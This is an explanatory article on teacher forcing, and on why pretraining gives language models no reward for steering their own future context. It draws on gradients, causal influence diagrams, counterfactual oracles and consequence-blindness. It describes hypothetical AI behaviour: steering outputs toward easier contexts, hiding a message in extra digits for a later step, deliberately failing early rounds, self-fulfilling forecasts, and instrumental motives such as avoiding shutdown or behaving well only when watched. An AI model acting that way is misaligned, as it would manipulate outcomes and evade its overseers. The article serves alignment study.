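# Teacher forcing and whether language models have an incentive to steer their own future context

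## How language models are trained and how they generate text

Teacher forcing is a method of training models that predict sequences. At each step, the model receives the true earlier part of the sequence, regardless of what it would have produced, and predicts what comes next. The usual left-to-right large language models all begin training this way, by predicting existing text one word at a time. When a model generates text, its own output becomes part of its input, so what it writes earlier affects what it has to predict later. This matters for AI safety because a system that can influence its own inputs might score well by making them easier to predict instead of by predicting them well.

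### Tokens, context and prediction

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is a chatbot. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words mostly take one token each, while a twelve-word German title by Einstein takes 27. The tokens a model predicts from are its context, or prefix, which in current models can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

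The model outputs a predictive distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to one. The running example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook is the prefix "So long and thanks for". They reduce the vocabulary to four words to simplify the arithmetic, and give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, but the example is otherwise the same. Choosing a word from the distribution is a separate step, which training leaves out.

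### Log loss and entropy

Training usually scores a predicted distribution by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The possible losses for the example prefix are as follows.

| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Log loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
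| the | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 |

The loss for each token depends only on the probability the model gave the true token. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. For a whole passage, trainers average the loss over all the tokens.

Entropy can be calculated from the same four losses without knowing the true next token. It is the sum of the losses, each weighted by the model's own probability for that token, and here it is 1.21 nats. This is the average loss the model would have at this point if its probabilities were right. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A flat distribution over four words has an entropy of 1.39 nats, and complete certainty has an entropy of zero.

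After "all" is added to the prefix, the next-token distribution in the textbook's figures is 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of", with an entropy of 0.71 nats. Some contexts are easier to continue than others, but low entropy does not guarantee a low loss, since a model can be confident and wrong.

### Teacher forcing

Jurafsky and Martin explain training through a guessing game that the computer scientist Claude Shannon used around 1950 to study how predictable English is. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it piece by piece. After a wrong guess, the first player gives the right answer and the game continues from there, so wrong guesses never change the passage. In Shannon's own sample, which went letter by letter, the player guessed "THE" unaided but had to be told the first three letters of "ROOM" before guessing the fourth.

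A language model in training is in the guesser's position. Suppose the training text contains the line "So long and thanks for the memories". Given the first five words as context, the model favours "all", with a probability of 0.44. The true token is "the", so the loss is 1.11 nats. The backpropagation algorithm then computes how each of the network's weights contributed to the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make "the" more probable after this prefix. At the next position, the context is "So long and thanks for the", which contains the true token instead of the model's favoured "all".

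If the model had put a probability of 0.99 on "all", its loss would have been at least 4.6 nats, but the next context would have been the same. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that the next input is the true token however wrong the prediction was. They regard this as a defect because a model trained this way gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

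Written out, the average loss over a passage of $T$ tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The token to the left of the bar is the one to predict, and the tokens to the right are the context. All of them come from the training text. The model supplies only the probabilities.

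The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so lowering this loss raises the probability the model gives to the whole text. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood training, and Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, treat "teacher forcing" as another name for it for sequence models. The method is also practical because the entire passage exists beforehand, which lets a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) predict the tokens at every position at once, whereas it has to generate text one token at a time. During training, the weights change only after a whole batch of passages.

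The term "teacher forcing" predates large language models by about three decades. It comes from work on recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from each step to the next and may feed their outputs back in as inputs. Early in training most of those outputs are wrong, and a network that runs on them soon drifts far from the sequence it is supposed to learn. The standard reference for the remedy is Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). The paper defines teacher forcing as replacing a unit's actual output with the correct value, called the "teacher signal", in all later computation, wherever a correct value exists. Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* reproduces this definition.

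The 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser is the usual citation for teacher forcing, but probably not the origin of the idea. They described the technique as one that people already used often, and a technical report by Pearlmutter (1988), dated December 31, lists teacher forcing by name among its elaborations of a basic training procedure.

### Free-running generation

When generating text, the model computes the same distribution for the same five-word prefix, but without a training document to supply the next token. Instead, a sampling procedure draws one token at random according to the probabilities. If it draws "all", the program appends "all" to the context, and the model computes a new distribution for "So long and thanks for all", which assigns 0.77 to "the". These steps repeat until the procedure draws a special token that marks the end. Lamb and colleagues call this the free-running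 mode, in contrast to the teacher-forcing mode.

In the training step, "all" was a wrong prediction and was left out of the next input, but during generation it becomes part of the text, and every later prediction depends on it. If the model had sampled "that", which had an 8% probability, it would now be continuing a different sentence. An odd choice can lead to odder ones because the model is then continuing a kind of prefix that may never have appeared in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

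Whoever runs the model chooses how each token is drawn from the distribution. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, and according to Jurafsky and Martin the results are generic and often repetitive. Plain sampling can produce strange sentences, because there are so many unlikely tokens that some of them are drawn fairly often. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Temperature doesn't change the network's weights, so very predictable output can come from the operator's settings alone and isn't by itself evidence that the model is steering its own context.

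### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model only predicts tokens under teacher forcing. The corpus is mostly text from the web, which developers filter for quality and safety and supplement with books and reference works. As an example of the scale, Jurafsky and Martin cite Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on a corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which can continue almost any text but continues a request as it would any other text. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a GPT model was told to translate "The small dog" into French and replied, in English, that the small dog had crossed the road.

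Post-training is everything developers do to a base model afterwards to make it more useful and less harmful. It usually starts with instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. This stage keeps the teacher-forced log loss, as Shen and colleagues point out, but normally counts only the response tokens. In preference alignment, which comes next, a model typically generates two candidate answers, people or another model judge which is better, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the model receives a reward for a correct response. By this point the loss formula above no longer describes the training. The model often writes the text it learns from, and the score can depend on the whole response.

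### Steering

A predictive model can sometimes influence what it predicts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender system judged by how accurately it predicts what users will click. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting its existing users, or because the articles it shows change the users or drive some away, leaving an audience that is easier to predict. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and lose the moderates, which can look like progress if performance is measured by accuracy. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. They say there is an incentive for a behaviour whenever it would improve performance, whether or not the system learns it.

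For a language model, the context plays the role of the users. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", suppose that the four words follow in real text in exactly the proportions the model gave. Predicting those proportions then gives an average loss of 1.21 nats. Suppose also that the text after "the" is hard to predict, since almost any noun might come next, while the text after "all" is easy to predict. A model might then put 0.80 on "all" and only 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 on the other three words, because the text after "all" is easier to predict. Its average loss on this token would rise to 1.54 nats. In free-running generation, it would also reach the easy context much more often, and its later predictions could be more confident.

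Steering means choosing a token because of the later context it leads to, even though this makes the prediction of the next token less accurate. "Choosing" here includes shifting probability towards a token, because the model itself outputs only probabilities. Much behaviour that looks like steering from outside does not meet this definition. A model that falls into a dull, repetitive passage is not steering if each token was its best prediction of what a text like that would contain next. Nor is a model steering if it writes "all" 44% of the time because that is its best estimate of the word's probability, even if the word after "all" is easy to predict.

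In free-running generation, a language model could steer its future context because the tokens it generates become part of that context. But the model gets its weights from training, and in pretraining the next context is the same whatever the model predicts. The question remains whether a language model could still learn to steer its context, as the recommender can steer its users, and whether anything in its training would reward it for doing so.

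## Why the pretraining loss gives no credit for changing later context

Pretraining doesn't reward a language model for steering its context, because the model's predictions during training never change the text that comes next. Deriving the gradient of the loss makes this precise and shows the conditions under which training would reward steering. Some later stages of training meet those conditions.

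### The gradient of the teacher-forced loss

The loss formula in the previous section covered one passage. Over the whole of training, the loss is an expected value over a distribution of text, called $D$ here:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. This version sums the losses, while the earlier one averaged them, but this difference only changes the scale.

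The small print under the expectation sign, $x \sim D$, matters most. It means that the passages come from $D$, and since other people wrote them before training began, $D$ does not depend on the weights $\theta$. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and gradient descent steps the opposite way. Only the part inside the brackets depends on $\theta$, so only that part needs differentiating:

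$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\nabla \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Each training step makes the true tokens more probable and the alternatives less probable. Suppose the model gives "all" too high a probability after "So long and thanks for". The correction depends on how often "all" follows that prefix in the corpus, and is the same whether the text after "all" is easy or hard to predict. The later terms in the loss don't depend on the probability the model gave "all" either, because their prefixes come from the corpus.

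### An objective scored on the model's own samples

Now suppose the model writes the passage itself. Call the sampled text $y$, and give each token a cost $c_t$. If the aim is text that the model finds predictable, the natural cost is the model's surprise at its own token, $-\ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. The objective is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right]$$

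This looks much like the first formula, but $\theta$ now appears under the expectation sign as well as inside the brackets. Changing the weights changes the costs of a given text, and it also changes which texts the model writes. The gradient needs a term for each effect:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla c_t \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \sum_{s=t}^{T} c_s\right]$$

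*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this result for any calculation that mixes random draws with differentiable functions. The general version follows from the product rule and the fact that the gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\ln p$.

The first term measures how the losses on the sampled text change with the weights while the text stays fixed. It corresponds to the teacher-forced gradient.

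The second term has no counterpart there. For each sampled token, it takes the direction that would make the token more probable and multiplies it by the sum of the token's own cost and all later costs. Earlier costs are left out because the token could not have influenced them. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so it makes tokens followed by high costs less likely and, by comparison, tokens followed by low costs more likely. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) explains that training with this kind of estimate reinforces samples that happened to lead to a lower total cost. An early token therefore gains or loses probability because of what happened later, which is the kind of credit that matters for steering.

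When $J$ measures the model's own surprise, the direct term in its gradient averages to zero. The model's probabilities always add up to one, so the average of $\nabla \ln p_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero whatever the weights are. The model therefore learns from $J$ only through the credit term, even though the direct term is all it learns from under the teacher-forced loss.

Researchers have trained models on objectives of the second kind. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a reinforcement learning method whose only reward is negative entropy. The paper reports that minimising entropy can substantially improve performance on hard mathematics, physics and coding tasks without labelled data.

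### A two-token example

The difference is easiest to see in a language whose texts are all two tokens long. The first token is 0 or 1, each with true probability 0.5. The second token is always the same after 0, but after 1 it is one of eight equally likely tokens. Suppose the model already has the right probabilities for the second token and only has to learn $q$, the probability it gives to 0 as the first token.

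The teacher-forced loss is

$$L(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 8$$

The last part is the loss on the second token. Half of the training texts begin with 1, and each of those has a loss of $\ln 8$, or 2.079 nats, at the second position. The model can't make fewer training texts begin with 1 by predicting 0 more often, so $q$ doesn't appear in this part of the loss.

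The model's expected surprise at its own samples is

$$J(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q) + (1-q)\ln 8$$

Here the weight on $\ln 8$ is $1-q$, because the model itself now decides how often a text begins with 1.

| $q$ | Teacher-forced loss, first token | Teacher-forced loss, second token | Teacher-forced loss, total | Surprise at own samples, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.040 | 1.733 | 1.733 |
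| 0.7 | 0.780 | 1.040 | 1.820 | 1.235 |
| 0.9 | 1.204 | 1.040 | 2.244 | 0.533 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.040 | infinite | 0 |

The two objectives are equal at $q = 0.5$ and diverge as $q$ rises. The teacher-forced loss is lowest there, since 0.5 is the true probability. At $q = 0.9$ it is half a nat higher, all from the first token, and gradient descent would lower $q$. Surprise at the model's own samples falls to zero at $q = 1$, where the model writes the same two tokens every time. Such a model would be useless as a predictor because it would give zero probability to half of the real texts.

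At $q = 0.5$, the teacher-forced loss is flat, so training leaves $q$ unchanged. The second objective has a slope of $-\ln 8$ at the same point, all of which comes from the second token through the credit term. The first token contributes nothing to the slope because its entropy is highest when the two options are equally likely, and a curve is flat at its maximum.

Someone might reply that the comparison is unfair, because $J$ changes two things at once. The model supplies the context and also the answers it is graded on, so it could score well through sheer overconfidence, even in texts of a single token. A third objective separates the two. Grade the first prediction against a real first token, as in pretraining. Then throw that token away, let the model's own sample set the context, and draw the second token from the true probabilities for that context. The expected loss becomes

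$$M(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q) + (1-q)\ln 8$$

The total loss is lowest at about $q = 0.81$, where it is 1.331 nats. Compared with the honest $q = 0.5$, the model's loss is 0.25 nats higher on the first token and 0.65 nats lower on the second. This is steering as defined earlier, because the model trades accuracy on the next token for an easier context. It happens even though every answer comes from the real language.

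Whether training rewards steering also depends on how it computes the gradient. If the calculation treats the sampled context as fixed, it ignores the effect of $q$ on the last part of $M$, and $q$ settles back at 0.5. A model that writes its own context can steer it, but training rewards this only if the gradient accounts for the effect of the model's output on that context. This distinction matters for some fine-tuning methods.

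### Thinking ahead, preparing features and steering

A trained language model can take account of later text without trying to steer it, but "myopic" has been used to describe the lack of either. The online post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings. A myopic model may take no account of the future at all, may optimize only the accuracy of its next prediction, or may choose outputs without regard to their effects. According to the post, pretraining creates pressure only for the third, which it calls consequence-blindness.

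In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave a toy model that shows how the three come apart. The data are triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$, which one can think of as a prompt, a first token and a second token. The model has three parts. The first, $f$, reads $x$ and turns it into an internal representation. The second, $g_1$, predicts $z_1$ from that representation. The third, $g_2$, predicts $z_2$ from the same representation and from $z_1$. For one triplet, the training loss is

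$$\ell\big(z_1,\; g_1(f(x))\big) + \ell\big(z_2,\; g_2(f(x), z_1)\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction. Training adjusts $g_1$ using the first error, $g_2$ using the second, and $f$ using both. The two predictors share $f$ because each of them has to interpret $x$, and doing so once is cheaper. As in teacher forcing, the $z_1$ that goes into $g_2$ is the true one from the data.

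Sometimes the best prediction of $z_1$ depends on what $z_2$ is likely to be. The post's example is chess, where predicting a strong player's next move means considering the replies several moves ahead. A model that predicts game records has to do something similar. In the toy model, $g_1$ would learn to work out $z_2$ because that reduces the error on $z_1$. Pretraining rewards this thinking ahead entirely through the loss on the current token.

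Since $f$ serves both predictors, it can learn to compute features that help with the later prediction, $z_2$, but not with $z_1$. If $f$ is small, it has to divide its capacity between the two, and when $z_1$ is easy it will use most of that capacity for $z_2$. It may even lose some accuracy on $z_1$ to gain more on $z_2$.

Transformers have the same arrangement, because their attention layers let each position read the internal states that the network computed at earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate out the resulting gradients by imagining that the network has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, at each position $i$. If $\ell_j$ is the expected loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

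$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the current prediction. The terms with $j > i$ reward the network for computing something at position $i$ that is useful at position $j$, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. In the post's example, models look up facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as the name appears in a text, although the next word is almost certainly "is" and the location only matters later. When Wu and colleagues blocked the gradients between positions in a small GPT-2 model, its loss rose only from 3.28 to 3.40, though pre-caching appeared to matter more in larger models.

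A feature that seems to look forward can come from weight sharing rather than pre-caching. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that a real transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps with the immediate prediction at one position, the network will tend to compute it at other positions too, even where it has no immediate use.

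Pre-caching does involve a kind of credit for later results. The error at a later position flows back through attention to the internal states at earlier positions, so training can make those states more useful for later predictions. The error doesn't flow back through the earlier predictions, because the training text supplied the tokens. Predicting a different token therefore can't reduce the later error.

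Oesterheld supposes that $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0, and depends on $x$ in a complicated way when $z_1$ is 1. This has the same structure as the two-token example. If $g_1$ leaned towards 0 to steer towards the easy case, it would do worse on $z_1$, and $g_2$ would still face the same mix of easy and hard cases.

His other example uses Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Let $x$ be 10, so that $z_1$ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and $z_2$ is the eleventh, 89. Suppose $g_2$ is too small to work out 89 without help. If $g_1$ answered 55.0000000000034, it would include the ninth number, 34, in the last decimals, and $g_2$ would only have to add 55 and 34. This is steering by leaving a message in the context. It fails under the toy model's training because $g_2$ receives the plain 55 from the data whatever $g_1$ wrote, and the extra digits make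 $g_1$'s answer slightly wrong.

Oesterheld also considers a variant in which $g_2$ receives $g_1$'s prediction during training instead of the true $z_1$. Training would still not push $g_1$ towards predictions that help $g_2$, because the error on $z_2$ is not used to update $g_1$. But both errors are used to update $f$, so $f$ could learn to give $g_1$ a representation that leads to a prediction useful to $g_2$, unless the training procedure deliberately prevents this. An ordinary language model uses the same weights for all three parts, so under this kind of training it would resemble $f$ more than $g_1$.

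Because a network's capacity is limited, using some of it for later tokens will make some of its probabilities for the current token wrong. Some of these errors will happen to favour tokens that are easy to continue, but the loss penalises them just as it penalises errors in the opposite direction. A pretrained model may therefore show biases of this kind even though pretraining never rewarded them for their effect on later context.

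### The result as a causal diagram

The argument so far has relied on gradients, but a causal influence diagram leads to the same conclusion without assuming gradient descent. Such a diagram has a node for a decision, a node for the utility that the decision is meant to increase, and nodes for the other variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The recommender system from the previous section is a standard example. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw it in *Agent Incentives* with the choice of posts as the decision and the user's clicks as the utility. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks.

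Everitt and colleagues then define an instrumental control incentive, which captures whether a system could gain by using its decision to influence a particular variable $X$. There is one if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid \text{observations}\right]$$

for some alternative decision $d$. On the right is the ordinary expected utility $U$. On the left is the utility if $X$ took the value that $d$ would have given it, while the system's actual decision still had its usual effect on everything else. If the two sides differ, the decision's influence on $X$ matters to the utility in its own right. Side effects don't count. A system may change some variable every time it acts, but if the change never reaches the utility, it has no incentive to control that variable.

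They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through $X$ to the utility. User opinions lie on such a path, so the recommender may have an incentive to influence them.

For a language model, the decision is its prediction at one position, and the utility is the negative of the total loss. When the model is graded on its own samples, the path is complete:

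$$\text{prediction} \rightarrow \text{sampled token} \rightarrow \text{later context} \rightarrow \text{later loss}$$

Under teacher forcing, the later context has a different cause:

$$\text{training text} \rightarrow \text{later context} \rightarrow \text{later loss}$$

The prediction affects only the loss on its own token. There is no path from it through the later context to the loss, so by the theorem there can be no incentive to control that context, regardless of the probabilities in the language.

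Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from the value of control, which requires only that the system would benefit if it could set a variable. Later context has value of control in pretraining because easier text would give a lower loss, but the model has no way to make the text easier.

The theorem covers only one decision, whereas a language model makes a prediction at every position. But that one decision can be the choice of a whole policy, which here means the weights. The weights affect the later loss through the internal states that attention reads, so this version of the diagram allows an incentive to control those states (pre-caching). It still has no path from the weights to the training text.

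Designers can break a path at either end. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks it would get according to a separate model of the user's original preferences, so the posts can still change the user's opinions without affecting the reward. Teacher forcing breaks the path at the other end, so the prediction no longer affects the later context, although that context still affects the loss.

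A closer parallel is a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct answers about the future, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) consider in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true, so the system has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. One proposed remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which tosses a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on how it compares with what happens. The system is therefore never rewarded for an answer that could have changed the outcome.

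Pretraining and ordinary text generation are separated in much the same way, since the pretraining loss never grades the outputs that enter the text. The parallel holds only as far as that separation does. The arrow is missing from the diagram because the corpus existed before the model's predictions did, and its absence would need to be reconsidered if those predictions entered later training data.

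The diagrams also have limits. A missing path rules out the incentive, but the presence of one doesn't guarantee it. In the two-token language, for example, a model would have no easier context to steer toward if the second token were equally hard to predict after 0 and after 1. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is. Because the definition concerns optimal policies, it describes what the objective rewards, not what a particular network has learned to do.

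### Greedy and lookahead prediction

The theory of forecasting suggests an objection to this argument. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. A forecaster who minimises the loss on each token without looking ahead will therefore arrive at the same probabilities as one who looks ahead and minimises the loss on the whole text. According to the objection, if the two sets of probabilities always coincide, it makes no difference whether a training method takes account of later tokens, and teacher forcing plays no part in the absence of steering.

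The premise is correct for a fixed body of text. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show how far it goes. They compare next-token predictors with models that score complete sequences and turn those scores into probabilities. Using the chain rule of probability, they prove that every model of one kind corresponds to exactly one model of the other. In the next-token version, the score of a token $y$ in context $c$ is

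$$S(c, y) = r(c, y) + V(c, y)$$

where $r$ is an immediate score and $V$ summarises everything that could follow. More precisely, $V$ is the logarithm of the sum of $e^S$ over all the possible tokens after $y$, and is left out when $y$ ends the text. This is a special case of an equation from reinforcement learning, in which an agent values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. Blondel and colleagues see the result as partial theoretical support for teacher forcing, since it explains how a next-token predictor can look ahead at all.

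It might also seem to bring steering back, because a predictor that assigns a value to future contexts sounds like one that would prefer some of them. In the two-token language, it has no such preference. The one text that starts with 0 has a probability of 1/2, and each of the eight that start with 1 has a probability of 1/16. If the score of a complete text is the logarithm of its probability, and all of that score arrives with the last token, then

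$$V(0) = \ln \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad V(1) = \ln\left(8 \times \tfrac{1}{16}\right) = \ln \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The two values are equal, so the predictor correctly gives 0 and 1 the same probability. Looking ahead here means adding up the probabilities of the continuations. The total is the same whether the probability is all on one continuation or spread over eight, so a future that is easy to predict counts for no more than one that is hard to predict.

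The exact correspondence assumes a model that can represent any function. Real networks have limited capacity, so training a network on whole passages can give a different result from training each position only to predict its own token. Pre-caching is an example. Reaching the lowest achievable loss may require worse predictions at some positions in exchange for better ones at others, but the training text is still fixed at every position.

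Once the text depends on the predictions, greedy and lookahead prediction are no longer equivalent. In the third objective above, where real tokens provide the answers but the model's sample sets the context, a forecaster who minimises only the loss on the first token still chooses $q = 0.5$, while one who minimises the total loss chooses 0.81. Both are scored with the same log loss, which is still proper for any fixed context. But it doesn't guarantee honest predictions from a forecaster who can influence which context comes next. Under teacher forcing, the model has no such influence.

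## What the missing incentive would protect against, and what it would not

Pretraining gives a model no reward for steering its later context. Some AI safety researchers hope for the stronger property that the trained model will be consequence-blind, meaning it chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. Rubi and Johannes introduced the term in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), a post about oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. If the property held, it would remove several standard worries about advanced AI.

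### The safety argument

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* considers a model that, when people use it, ignores the effects of its predictions, as the pretraining loss does. Such a model has no instrumental reasons, meaning reasons to do one thing because it leads to another. A capable AI might acquire resources, avoid shutdown or behave well only while people are watching, because these things help with almost any goal. They help only through their effects, so a model that ignores its effects has no instrumental reason to do them.

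The argument also covers self-fulfilling prophecies. Rubi and Johannes imagine a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would be correct, so an oracle that accounts for its own influence has to choose between them based on something other than accuracy, and nobody knows what that would be. A consequence-blind oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has one best answer.

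In a hospital example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), patients get extra care if their predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, because it is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, and so the closest to the 90% death rate that follows. Its expected log loss is 0.44 nats. A consequence-blind model that learned from patients without extra care would predict 90%. The patients would then get the care and only 20% of them would die, but the expected loss would rise to 1.86 nats. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* accepts this kind of error because consequence-blindness probably makes alignment easier.

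*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) bases a safety proposal on this general kind of predictor. Language models would predict, for example, what a researcher would have written after a year of work on a problem, so people could get useful research without building an AI that pursues goals. The proposal assumes that the model doesn't steer. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that did steer would push the world toward being more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be bad ones, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

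A model that doesn't steer its future context could still not be consequence-blind. It might optimize each answer separately and choose a self-fulfilling one because that makes the answer more accurate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a predictor that optimizes only the accuracy of its current answer has this incentive whenever the answer can affect the outcome. Pretraining rewards neither steering nor choosing self-fulfilling answers.

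### Counterfactual oracles and lonely decision theory

The counterfactual oracle from the previous section earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, write the reward as

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $F$ is the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and $o$ is the oracle's answer. $E$ is the rare event that the answer stays hidden, and $I_E$ is 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, for example $-(F-o)^2$. Because answers that people read earn nothing, the oracle's best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody saw the forecast.

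Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If investors saw it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come exactly true, but training did not push the network toward it, because the network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) later concluded that a simple sequence predictor could replace the reward-maximising oracle, which brings the design closer to a language model.

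This design penalises an oracle for taking its own influence into account, but pretraining does not penalise a language model for doing so. People usually read the oracle's forecasts, but it is rewarded only for the rare ones they don't read, so it would lose reward if it answered 10.5 because it expected an audience. In pretraining, the model's predictions cannot change the corpus, so a model that would take its influence into account if it had any makes the same predictions as one that wouldn't. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the training data give a language model no incentive either to consider or to ignore the impact of its predictions.

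Counterfactual oracles have a weakness because people still want an answer when the oracle's answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first may foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem with two companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast stays hidden but accounts for people reading the other one. The two can settle only on forecasts that come true when people read them, so the self-fulfilling prophecy returns.

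Another approach builds the blindness into how a system makes decisions. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a "lonely" version, LCDT, which evaluates an action as if it could not affect any other agent's decision. LCDT cuts the last causal link on every path from the action to such a decision and uses a fixed guess about the decision instead. It treats the system's own future decisions as another agent's.

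One of the post's test problems is a simple example of steering. An agent has to match a person's choices over several rounds, and it knows every choice but the last. If the agent gets all the earlier rounds wrong, the person copies its answer in the last round. Otherwise, the person's last choice is random. The payoffs make it worthwhile to fail the early rounds, so an agent that uses ordinary causal decision theory fails them deliberately. An LCDT agent assumes that its early answers can't affect the person's last choice, so it answers the early rounds correctly.

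This makes LCDT agents less useful in some ways. An LCDT agent can't ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking would change what the person does. It also needs a world model that labels every agent. If it represents a person as a collection of parts and labels none of them as an agent, it can deceive that person. It can still make long-term plans that involve no other agents, such as taking the first step towards a paperclip factory.

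According to a commenter on the post, the counterfactual oracle breaks the first link in the chain from an answer to a human decision, because nobody reads the answer, while LCDT breaks the last link. Rubi and Johannes consider consequence-blindness in an oracle equivalent to following LCDT. That defines the property clearly but doesn't explain how to train for it, and Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a predictor learns.

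### Simulators and simulated characters

Consequence-blindness concerns a model's reasons for an output and doesn't limit the content, so a consequence-blind model can still write power-seeking text. Its training data includes the words of politicians, fraudsters and people negotiating a pay rise, and predicting those words well means writing what such people would write. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes the simulator (the model) from the simulacra (the characters it simulates). If a model continues a fraudster's email, the email serves the fraudster's aims rather than the model's, but if someone sends it, the victim loses as much money as if the aims were the model's own.

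The people in the corpus also steer each other. A lawyer may ask a question that leaves the witness only one possible answer, and a model that predicts court transcripts well will write that question because the lawyer would most likely ask it. The predictable answer that follows is therefore not evidence that the model is steering.

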